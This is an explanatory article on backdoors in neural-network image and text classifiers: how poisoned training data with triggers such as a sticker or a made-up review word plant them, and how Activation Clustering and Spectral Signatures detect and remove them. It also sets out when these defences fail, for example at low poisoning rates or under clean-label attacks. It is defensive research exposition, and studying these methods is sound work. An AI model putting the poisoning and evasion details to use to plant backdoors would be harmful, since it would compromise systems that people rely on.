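# Detecting and removing neural network backdoors by inspecting internal representations

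## What a backdoor is and what a defender can inspect

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An attacker can plant one by adding altered examples to the training data or, with more access, by tampering with the training procedure or the finished weights. Because the network behaves as its owner expects on every input without the trigger, some defences inspect the values it computes between input and output. They search for inputs or components that behave unlike the rest, then try to repair the model.

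The standard example of a backdoor is in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used a network that classifies traffic signs as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. Gu and colleagues started with 8,612 images of US traffic signs. They added a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, to pictures of stop signs, relabeled them "speed limit" and included them in the training data. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. With a small image of a bomb or a flower instead of the square, the rate was 94.2% and 93.7%, respectively. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

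In this example the yellow square is the trigger, each altered picture is a poisoned sample, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it as

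$$\Pr[\,f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\,],$$

where $f$ is the model, $T$ adds the trigger to an input $x$, $y$ is the input's true class and $t$ is the target class. The condition $y \neq t$ leaves out inputs that belong to the target class anyway. Some authors drop it, among them Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*. On a test set with ten equal classes, a perfect model with no backdoor would then show an attack success rate of 10%.

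The poisoning rate can mean the poisoned share of the whole training set or of a single class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) uses a separate symbol for each. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs on which researchers test many of these defences, has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. If an attacker puts 250 poisoned images under one label, they make up roughly 5% of that class and 0.5% of the whole set. The larger figure applies to a defence that examines one class at a time.

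Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because the test images carry no trigger. The yellow-square network scored 89.3% on clean images, against 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor, so a customer who accepts any model above an agreed accuracy would probably have accepted it. These averages hide a larger drop on clean speed-limit signs, where accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square and to 76.3% with the bomb. But a customer would notice the drop only by comparing the model with a backdoor-free version, which the customer does not have. Even that comparison may not help. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.3% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set with a simple patch and got an attack success rate of 100%, while clean accuracy was 94.7%, the same as for their unpoisoned model.

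### Neurons, channels and representations

A network computes its answer in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 1 and −2 and a bias of 0.5, inputs of 3 and 1 give 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the neuron is active. Inputs of 1 and 2 give 1 − 4 + 0.5 = −2.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron is inactive.

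Most of the image models in this field are convolutional, which means that a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the picture and produces one activation at each position. These activations form a map called a channel. If the filter responds to vertical edges, its channel has high values wherever the picture has a vertical edge. The last convolutional layer of the road-sign network has 256 channels. When researchers say they pruned a neuron in an image model, they usually mean they disabled a whole channel.

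The representation of an input is the vector of activations it produces at a chosen layer. Defenders tend to choose a late layer, because early layers respond to edges and patches of colour while later ones respond to features more closely related to the class. Gu and colleagues found a trace of their backdoor in the last convolutional layer of a road-sign network, where three groups of neurons fired only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons. Their digit-reading network had filters devoted to the trigger in its first layer, but they found no such filters in the road-sign networks. A defender therefore cannot assume that the trace will be in the same layer in every model.

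### The basic statistics, on six images

Real representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the statistics that the defences use. Suppose six training images are labelled "speed limit", and we record the activations of two neurons on each image. Four images show genuine speed-limit signs and give (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3). The other two show stop signs with a sticker and give (7, 9) and (9, 7). The defender sees all six pairs of numbers but does not know which come from the stop signs.

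The mean is the average of each coordinate, here (4, 4). The mean of the genuine signs alone is (2, 2), so the two poisoned samples have moved the class mean to a point where no image lies.

Covariance measures whether two activations rise and fall together. Subtract the mean from every image, multiply the two coordinates of each, and average the products. For the six images the result is about 7.7, which says that when one neuron is high the other tends to be high too. The same calculation on the four genuine signs gives 0. The variance of a single neuron, the average of its squared distances from the mean, is 9 for the six images and 1 for the genuine four. A covariance matrix collects all these numbers, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere:

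$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\mu)(r_i-\mu)^{\top} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 7.7\\ 7.7 & 9\end{pmatrix},$$

where $r_i$ is the representation of image $i$ and $\mu$ is the mean.

The principal direction is the direction along which the samples vary most, which is the eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with the largest eigenvalue. In the example, it is the diagonal on which both neurons rise equally. The variance is about 16.7 along this diagonal, compared with 1.3 at right angles to it. Measured from the mean along the diagonal, the genuine signs lie between −4.2 and −1.4, and both poisoned samples lie at 5.7. This single number per image separates the two groups, and computing it does not require knowing that there are two groups.

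K-means clustering looks for groups directly. The user picks the number of groups, k, and the algorithm starts with k centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. With k = 2, a poor start might place the centres at (1, 1) and (3, 1). In the first round, two genuine signs go to the first centre and everything else goes to the second, so the centres move to (1, 2) and (5.5, 5). In the second round, all four genuine signs are nearest to the first centre and the two stickered stop signs are nearest to the second, so the centres settle at (2, 2) and (8, 8). K-means always returns the number of groups the user asked for. It would split even the four genuine signs alone into two pairs, so a defender needs another test to tell whether a split is meaningful.

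### What the defender holds

How a defender can use these tools depends on whether they have the training data or only the finished model. White-box access means the defender can read a model's weights and activations and, for repair, change the weights. Trusted data are examples the defender knows are not poisoned.

A defender who trains the model already has white-box access to it, but the dataset may be poisoned, since it may come from the web, crowd workers or an outside supplier. *SCR* (2026), a recent method for finding poisoned samples, makes typical assumptions. The defender controls the architecture and the training, but does not know whether any samples are poisoned, how many are, what the trigger looks like or which class is the target. Any poisoned samples are in the defender's dataset, mixed in with the clean ones, so the defender can train a first model on everything, compare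 the representations within each class, discard the outliers and train again.

A defender in this situation doesn't always need trusted data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues designed the method in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) to work without any. They objected that earlier proposals required 10,000 to 60,000 verified images of handwritten digits, which is hard to supply outside a benchmark. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) also assumes no extra samples. Other methods use a small amount of trusted data. *SCR* uses a small set of labelled clean examples, and *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) suggests ten per class. A ten-class problem would then need a hundred images, which one person could check by eye.

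A defender who receives only a finished model has less to inspect. Whoever trained it may have chosen the data, the labels and the training procedure. The defender holds no poisoned samples, so comparing the representations of their clean images will not reveal a poisoned group. They can still look for neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, or whose responses or weights differ from those of their neighbours. The usual repairs are pruning, which disables chosen neurons or channels, and fine-tuning, which continues training on clean examples.

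White-box access now depends on whether the supplier offers the model file for download or only a web interface. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) points out that a user who can reach only the interface cannot modify the model at all. Trusted data also matter more than before. The defender uses them to see which neurons ordinary inputs activate, to fine-tune the model, and to check that a repair has not ruined its accuracy.

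Some retraining on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues tested this by adapting the backdoored US network to Swedish signs, as a user who downloaded it might. The adapted network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% when the trigger was present. For a network adapted from a clean original, accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. They retrained only the last, fully connected layers, so the neurons that respond to the trigger, which are in the convolutional layers, did not change.

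Li and colleagues note that defences for a finished model also work for someone who holds the training data, but defences that need the data are no use to someone who has only the model. This may be one reason why more defences are designed for trained models. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 defence papers and found that nearly 60% of the defences act on a trained model and 33% during training. They object that many methods assume access to clean training data, which someone who downloads a model from a public repository rarely has, and recommend using fresh samples of the same kind instead. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, make the same distinction between trainer and recipient for language models.

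### Why poisoned samples might stand apart

Sorting a dataset by its representations can work only if poisoned and clean samples with the same label form distinguishable groups. This assumption is called latent separability. Researchers have offered two reasons to expect this assumption to hold.

A backdoor trigger can predict a label more reliably than the ordinary features of an image do. In the poisoned road-sign data, every picture with a yellow square has the label "speed limit", while genuine signs vary with light, angle and distance. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that training pushes a network to amplify such a reliable signal, and that this moves poisoned samples away from clean ones. They compared 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images with the same label. In the raw pixels, the variation among the pictures hid the trigger, and the two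 groups overlapped along the principal direction. The same test separated them clearly in the network's learned representation. A defender therefore has to train a model on the suspect data to make the poison visible.

Chen and colleagues argue that a backdoored network reaches the same label through different computations for genuine and poisoned inputs, and that its activations record the difference. The network labels a genuine speed-limit sign correctly because it finds features of speed-limit signs. It gives a stickered stop sign the same label because it finds features of a stop sign together with a sticker. When they reduced the activations of a poisoned speed-limit class to three dimensions and plotted them, genuine and poisoned signs fell into two visible clusters.

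These arguments support an expectation but don't prove that it holds for a new attack. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. A model trained on the result became more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. ImageNet also contains a backdoor that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model more likely to predict "tennis ball". If a trigger can be as natural as a hat, then no method can tell triggers from ordinary features without assuming something about the data or the attack. Latent separability is one such assumption, but Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Separability can fail, since Tajalli and colleagues measured attacks that leave only a small trace in the representations.

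The hat pictures showed cats and were correctly labeled "cat". Poisoning a dataset with samples whose labels look plausible to a person is called clean-label poisoning. It suits an attacker who can submit examples but cannot label them. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared database and antivirus tools assign the label.

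Ordinary poisoned images are easier to catch by eye because their labels are wrong, as when a stop sign is labeled "speed limit". Tsipras and colleagues tried this kind of check on a training set with 100 poisoned images among 50,000. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank the training set by how badly each label fitted its image. They then inspected the 300 worst fits, about 20 of which were poisoned.

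Clean-label poisoning avoids the wrong labels that could expose an attack, but it is harder to carry out. Adding a trigger to correctly labelled images mostly fails, because the network can recognise the content and has little need to learn the trigger. When Tsipras and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class this way, the attack success rate rose above 50% for only one class. They then built versions that succeed while the labels still look right. Chen and colleagues' argument that clean and poisoned samples reach the same label by different routes fits those versions less well. It assumes that a poisoned sample plainly belongs to another class, such as a stop sign, but in a clean-label attack a picture that looks like a bird to a person is labelled "bird". The routes may still differ somewhat, because the altered pictures are hard to classify by their content and can carry traces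 of another class, so the network relies on the trigger instead.

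## Activation Clustering, which splits each class into two groups

Activation Clustering is the procedure that Chen and colleagues built on their idea that genuine and poisoned samples reach the same label by different routes. It is meant for a defender who holds the training data and trains the model, and it runs as follows:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data, poison included.
2. Run every training sample through the network and keep the activations of the last hidden layer.
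3. Sort these representations by class.
4. Reduce each class's representations to about ten dimensions.
5. Run k-means with k = 2 on each class.
6. Decide whether one of the two groups is poison.

Chen and colleagues chose most of the details by experiment. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, detection improved when they used only the last hidden layer. They reduced the number of dimensions because near and far points are at similar distances in very high-dimensional spaces. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data vary independently, worked better for this than principal component analysis. Using six, ten or fourteen components gave roughly equal results. K-means was faster and more accurate than the three other clustering algorithms they tried.

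### Deciding whether a split means anything

K-means divides every class in two, clean or not, so the defender still needs a rule for recognising poison. Chen and colleagues proposed three.

In exclusionary reclassification, the defender removes one group from the training data, trains a new model on the rest and uses it to classify the removed samples. Let $l$ be the number of removed samples that the new model assigns to their labelled class, and $p$ the number it assigns to the most common other class. If $l/p$ falls below a threshold, by default 1, the defender treats the group as poisoned and the other class as its source. For example, a model trained without the stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit" should classify them as stop signs.

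In the MNIST experiments, the trigger was a small pattern in the corner of the image, and each digit carrying it was labeled as the next digit up. The class of zeros therefore contained altered nines, which made up 15% of it. When Chen and colleagues removed the suspect group and trained a new model, it classified 90% of the group as nines and 1% as zeros, for a score of about 1/90, or 0.01. With no poison in the class, the new model classified 96% of the removed group as zeros, and the reported score was 15.18. These two figures don't quite agree, since 96% against at most 4% should give at least 24, but either score is far above 1. Across the ten classes in this comparison, the highest score for a poisoned class was 0.13 and the lowest for a clean class was 3.54, so the default threshold separated them correctly. This check requires another round of training.

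Comparing the sizes of the two groups takes much less computation. If the defender believes that an attacker could have poisoned at most 20% of a class, a group with less than 20% of the samples is suspect. This works only if the poisoned samples gather in one group, which they did more than 99% of the time, and clean classes split fairly evenly. Most did, but the clean class of fours split 70/30. In a class of warning signs with a poisoning rate of 30%, the smaller group held 29% of the samples. That is only one percentage point less than in the clean fours, which is too small a gap for any cutoff to be safe.

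The silhouette score measures how well two groups fit the data. For each sample it is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is the sample's average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the other group. The score for a class is the average over its samples. A value near 1 means two tight groups far apart, and a value near 0 means that the division is arbitrary. In the six-image example, separating the two stickered stop signs from the four genuine speed-limit signs gives 0.71, while splitting the genuine signs into two pairs gives 0.17.

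Real classes gave much less contrast. Clean ones scored between 0.07 and 0.11, and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. A threshold of 0.12 would have raised no false alarms but would have missed the poisoned twos, which scored 0.10, and the poisoned warning signs, which scored 0.09. The warning signs also scored 0.09 without poison, so comparing them with a trusted set would not have helped, although Chen and colleagues say that a poisoned class always scored higher than the same class without poison.

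| Class | Score $l/p$, poisoned / clean | Smaller group, poisoned / clean | Silhouette, poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.01 / 15.18 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 |
| Twos | 0.01 / 8.35 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Fours | 0 / 15.47 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 |
| Sevens, eights and nines merged | 0.01 / 23.74 | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 |
| Speed-limit signs | 0.13 / 3.54 | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 |
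| Warning signs | 0 / 5.83 | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Negative film reviews | 0.01 / 315.5 | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that exclusionary reclassification was the best of the three, and their figures support them.

### Tests on digits, road signs and reviews

With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, clustering the activations put 99.97% of samples in the right group. Clustering raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, while labeling every image clean would have been 90% accurate. The F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned samples found with the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, was 99.96% for activations and 15.8% for pixels. When the poisoning rate was 33%, accuracy on pixels rose to 90.8%, so using activations helped more when less of the data was poisoned.

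The results were perfect on LISA, a set of US road signs cut from video taken from a moving car, whether 15% or 33% of a class was poisoned. They were also perfect on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. There, Chen and colleagues added the made-up word "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. These poisoned reviews made up about a tenth of the negative class.

The reviews also show how a person can check a suspect group. K-means split the negative class into groups of 4,798 and 479 reviews, and Chen and colleagues ran a topic model, which lists words that tend to occur together, on each. The list for the large group included "bad" and "dull", while the list for the small group included "good", "fun" and the trigger word. One review in the small group was labeled negative but praised a film as the best indie of the year so far. For images, the defender can average the pictures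 in a group or tile them into a mosaic. The mosaic of the suspect speed-limit group showed stop signs with a sticker.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, Activation Clustering also worked on classes with natural subgroups, even though k-means could have separated those subgroups and left the poison mixed in. When they merged sevens, eights and nines into one class and poisoned it with altered fours, fives and sixes, accuracy was 99.9%. It was 100% on the LISA warning signs, which include pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights, when the poison came from both stop signs and speed limits. Their explanation is that training never required the network to distinguish sevens from eights once both had the same label, but still required it to distinguish fours from the merged class. The altered fours therefore stayed close to the genuine fours and far from the digits whose label they shared.

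They took these tests as evidence that the method copes with several backdoors at once. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) tried a harder case, with seven different triggers in CIFAR-10, each with its own target class. The poisoned samples made up about 8% of the dataset. Six existing defences were tested, including Activation Clustering, and all six failed. The average attack success rate after these defences was 64%, and it was 84% in a similar test on German road signs. Activation Clustering works class by class, and each target class contained only one backdoor, so the method never had to separate two. The failure may therefore have more to do with the kinds of trigger and their poisoning rates than with the number of triggers.

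### Repair by relabelling

Once the defender has found the poisoned samples, they can delete them and retrain the network from scratch. Chen and colleagues propose a faster repair. They relabel each poisoned sample with its source class, so that a stop sign with a sticker is labeled as a stop sign again, and continue training the existing network on these samples. This trains the network to give the correct answer even when the trigger is present.

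For an MNIST network trained with a third of its data poisoned, training on the relabelled samples converged after 14 epochs, or passes through the data, compared with 80 for training from scratch. Those 14 epochs were also shorter because they covered only the relabelled samples.

The repair reduced the error rates for the ten digits from between 31.3% and 35.2% to between 0% and 1.6%. For zeros, the rate fell from 35.2% to 0.96%. These tests mixed clean and triggered digits, so an error of about a third before the repair probably means the network got the clean ones right and nearly all the triggered ones wrong. Chen and colleagues do not give a separate attack success rate after the repair. If a third of the test digits carried the trigger, an overall error of 1.6% would still allow the attack to succeed on up to about 5% of them.

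### How much poison the method needs

All of these tests poisoned at least a tenth of the class, though other attacks need far less. On LISA, Chen and colleagues could not get a backdoor to work at 10% or less, so they could not test detection at those rates.

K-means has trouble with small groups for a reason that is easy to calculate. It minimises the total squared distance between the samples and their centres. Splitting $n$ samples into shares $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, with means a distance $d$ apart, reduces that total by

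$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\,n\,d^2.$$

The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.02 for a split that isolates 2% of the samples. Suppose an even split of the class gives two halves whose means are one unit apart. If 2% of the class is poisoned, k-means will choose that split over the correct one unless the means of the poisoned and clean samples are more than about 3.6 units apart. If 15% were poisoned, 1.4 units would be enough.

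Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, measured the effect on German road signs. They put a small yellow-green sticker on 50 km/h speed limit signs and labelled them as 80 km/h signs. They assumed the defender already knew which class to suspect, so they tested only the split. The attack success rate was 100% throughout.

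| Poisoned share of the class | Poison in the suspect group | Clean signs in the suspect group |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 91% | 3% |
| 15% | 99% | 28% |
| 10% | 96% | 14% |
| 5% | 21% | 40% |
| 2% | 0% | 46% |

At a 2% poisoning rate, k-means split the clean signs roughly in half and put none of the poison in the suspect group. Schulth and colleagues reduced the dimensions with PCA instead of ICA, which may have worsened these results. Their own method, which clusters maps of the pixels that most influenced each decision, found 91% of the poison at a 5% rate but also none at 2%.

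Too much poison causes a different failure if the defender relies on group size. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) flagged the smaller group only if it held at most 35% of its class. Tamang then combined the result with a score from Spectral Signatures, a method that ranks samples along the principal direction. On CIFAR-10, clustering alone found 92% of the poison when it made up 1% of the whole set and 96% when it made up 5%. At 10%, it flagged nothing in any of five runs, although the attack success rate was 97%. All the poison had gone into one class of 5,000 images, doubling its size, so half of that class was poisoned and neither group was likely to be small enough to flag. Tamang did not check whether k-means had separated the poisoned images from the clean ones.

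Tamang also ran the method five times on clean CIFAR-10 data, changing only the random seed. Three runs flagged no images, but the other two flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000. Tamang has no explanation for the difference.

How well the method works depends on the trigger as well as the amount of poison. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review with its own experiments, found that it worked on MNIST and LISA but much less well on CIFAR-10 with a single-pixel trigger, even though the comparison assumed that the method raised no false alarms in clean classes and always chose the correct group.

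Activation Clustering has had mixed results against clean-label poisoning. Schulth and colleagues tested it on the attack from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, with 5% to 33% of the class poisoned. The clustering found between 84% and 97% of the poisoned samples and flagged almost no clean signs. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested four newer clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the target class poisoned. After the defender removed the smaller groups and retrained, one attack's success rate fell from 91% to 4%, and clean accuracy fell by five percentage points. The other three attacks still succeeded 89% to 94% of the time, about as often as with no defence.

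Han et al. and Alex et al. both removed the smaller group without using exclusionary reclassification, the rule that did best in 2018. That rule could have reduced false alarms, but it could not have found poisoned examples that k-means had left in the larger group. It also works poorly against clean-label attacks. If a poisoned picture of a bird still looks like a bird, a model trained without the group may well classify it as a bird, and the group will pass as clean.

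### Whether it needs trusted data

Training, clustering and exclusionary reclassification use only the suspect data, as Chen and colleagues intended. Without trusted examples, these steps rely on assumptions about the poison that can be wrong. Exclusionary reclassification, for instance, works only if removing the suspect group also removes most of the poison. In the German test at 5%, about four fifths of the poison lay outside that group. A new model trained on the remaining data would probably learn the backdoor again and give the removed stickered signs the attacker's label, which would make the group look clean.

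The rules that take less computation rely on outside knowledge. The size rule requires an upper limit on the share of a class that an attacker could have poisoned. Chen and colleagues say the defender would ideally use clean, trusted data to set the threshold for the silhouette score. Their suggested range of 0.10 to 0.15 comes from experiments in which they knew which classes were poisoned.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that IBM released, includes the method. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that judges groups by their size, the distance between them or how tightly they cluster, and that can draw the image mosaics. The library's online documentation, *art.defences.detector.poison*, lists an option called "smaller", which marks the smaller group in each class as poison. On clean data that split fairly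 evenly, this option alone would flag close to half of the training set. The user can then run exclusionary reclassification, which checks the suspicious groups again and gives those that remain suspicious the label of their likely source class. Giving a whole group one new label suits poison that came from one class, but it would mislabel much of a group made up of fours, fives and sixes.

The toolbox also has two functions that carry out the repair. By default, they continue until the backdoor works on no more than 1% of the samples they test. Both require the user to supply the true label of every mislabelled sample. Chen and colleagues had those labels because they had poisoned the data themselves, but a defender would have to rely on the new model's predictions or look at the images. The documentation links to a paper on the limits of this defence. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness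 Toolbox v0.3.0*, which announced the release that added the defence, already warned that attackers who know which defence is in use can get around it.

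## Spectral Signatures, which scores samples along the dominant direction

Activation Clustering divides each class into two groups. Spectral Signatures, which Tran and colleagues published in the same year, instead ranks the samples of a class and removes those at the top. A sample ranks high if its representation lies far from the class mean along the principal direction. The method suits the same defender and also needs no clean examples, but it does need a number ε, an upper limit on the poisoned share of a class. The steps are:

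1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. For each class, record the representation $R(x_i)$ of every sample at a late layer and compute their mean $\hat R$.
3. Subtract the mean from each representation and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $M$.
4. Find the top right singular vector $v$ of $M$, which is the principal direction of the class.
5. Give each sample the score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
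6. Remove the share 1.5ε of the class that has the highest scores.
7. Train a new network from random weights on what remains of all the classes.

In the earlier example of six "speed limit" images, the principal direction is the diagonal. The four genuine signs score 2, 8, 8 and 18, and both stickered stop signs score 32. A third of the class is poisoned, so with ε = 1/3 the defender removes half of the class, which is both stop signs and the genuine sign that scored 18.

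The score squares the projection because the sign of the principal direction is arbitrary. If $v$ is a solution, so is $-v$, and the defender does not know which side of the mean the poisoned samples are on.

### Why poison changes the principal direction

Suppose the clean samples of a class have mean $\mu_D$ and covariance $\Sigma_D$, the poisoned ones have mean $\mu_W$ and covariance $\Sigma_W$, and a share ε of the class is poisoned. Write $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$ for the gap between the two means. The mean of the whole class is $\mu_F = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_D + \varepsilon\mu_W$. The clean mean therefore differs from it by $\varepsilon\Delta$, and the poisoned mean by $-(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$. Measured around the class mean, the two groups have

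$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[(X-\mu_F)(X-\mu_F)^\top\big] = \Sigma_D + \varepsilon^2\Delta\Delta^\top,$$

$$\mathbb{E}_W\big[(X-\mu_F)(X-\mu_F)^\top\big] = \Sigma_W + (1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

Weighting the first line by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$ gives the covariance of the class:

$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

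The first two terms average the ordinary variation within each group. The last term comes from the gap between the groups and adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ to the variance along $\Delta$, but nothing in perpendicular directions. If this addition is large enough, the principal direction turns towards $\Delta$, and projecting onto it separates the groups. K-means depends on the same quantity, so both methods lose signal as poisoned samples become rarer.

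If ε = 0.05, $\|\Delta\|^2 = 150$, and neither group has a variance above σ² = 1 in any direction, the poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 150, or about 7.1, to the variance along Δ. The variance in every direction perpendicular to Δ is still at most 1. An inequality in Tran and colleagues' proof then puts the principal direction within about 22 degrees of Δ. If it pointed exactly along Δ, the clean samples would be centred 0.6 units from the class mean and the poisoned ones 11.6 units away on the other side. Squaring each sample's distance from the class mean along Δ would give an average score of at most about 1.4 for clean samples and at least 135 for poisoned ones.

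Tran and colleagues prove that the method works whenever

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The method works if some cutoff score has less than a share ε of the clean samples above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned samples below it. In a class of 5,000 with 250 poisoned samples (ε = 0.05), up to 237 clean samples could still score above the cutoff, nearly as many as the poisoned ones, so it makes sense to remove somewhat more than a share ε of the class.

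The condition becomes much harder to meet when the attacker uses less poison:

| Poisoned share of the class | $\Vert\Delta\Vert^2$ required if σ² = 1 | Distance between means required | Variance added if $\Vert\Delta\Vert^2$ = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 7.7 | 13.5 |
| 5% | 120 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| 1% | 600 | 24.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5% | 1,200 | 34.6 | 0.7 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the poison may add less variance than an ordinary feature of the class. The principal direction could then follow that feature, and the scores would pick out unusual clean images. *SPECTRE* (2021), which proposes a remedy for cases with few poisoned samples, treats 512 as enough for the 2018 method to detect.

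The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds whatever the shape of the distribution and is therefore loose for most distributions. A version for finite datasets replaces the 6 with a 10 and requires more samples when the representation has more dimensions or the poison is rarer. The worked case above, at 150, meets the first condition but not the second, which requires 200.

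A defender cannot check either version without knowing which samples are poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues object more broadly to borrowing from robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data. The field's guarantees depend on strong assumptions about the distribution of the clean data, and nobody has formally described that distribution for photographs.

### Why pixels and vector lengths do not suffice

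The same condition explains why clean and poisoned images overlapped in the raw pixels. Images of birds differ in colour, background and pose, so σ² is large, and a small trigger changes the average image very little. Training often includes shifting and mirroring the images, which also moves the trigger. Tran and colleagues turned this off so that the trigger stayed in one place, but the signal in the pixels was still too weak to detect.

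Spectral Signatures also tested simpler statistics on the learned representations. Vector length separated clean from poisoned images to some extent, but many images in the two groups had similar lengths. Length ignores direction, so a clean image with strong activations can have the same length as a poisoned one whose activations point elsewhere. Projecting onto a random direction did not separate the groups. In a space of 100 dimensions, a random direction typically preserves only about a tenth of the distance between the two groups' means, whereas the principal direction can preserve nearly all of it.

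### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Tran and colleagues trained a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Each attack added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, marked with a small coloured trigger, to a target class of 5,000 images. They varied the trigger and used eight pairs of source and target classes. The method worked at many of the later layers, and they report results for the second-to-last block, where it removed the most poisoned images on average.

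The singular values of the centred representations, which grow with the variance in each direction, show the effect that the derivation predicts:

| Images in the class | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

In both classes, the poison seems to have added a new top direction and moved the existing ones down one place. For birds, the largest value before poisoning (1,194) is close to the second largest after poisoning (1,207), and the second largest before is close to the third largest after.

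These figures also give a rough idea of how much stricter the theory's condition is than it needs to be. The poison moved the mean of the bird class by 6.2 units, which should equal $\varepsilon\|\Delta\|$. Assuming 500 poisoned images among 5,500, $\|\Delta\|$ is about 68 and its square about 4,600. The largest variance among the clean birds is about 1,194² / 5,000, or 285, so the condition would require $\|\Delta\|^2$ to be at least 18,800. The estimated value is only about a quarter of that, yet the scores of clean and poisoned images separated clearly.

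Filtering removed nearly all the poisoned samples in most runs. The table shows selected runs, and its last column gives the rate at which a network trained on clean data misclassifies the marked images as the target class.

| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Network trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
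| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Dog | 250 | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Cat, another trigger | 250 | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |

A clean network makes almost as many of these mistakes as the network in the last row, so the 8.3% there does not mean the backdoor survived. Across all the ResNet runs, the largest gap between a filtered network and a clean one was 1.5 percentage points. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93% throughout. A second architecture, VGG, gave similar results, although 250 images were often too few to plant a backdoor in it.

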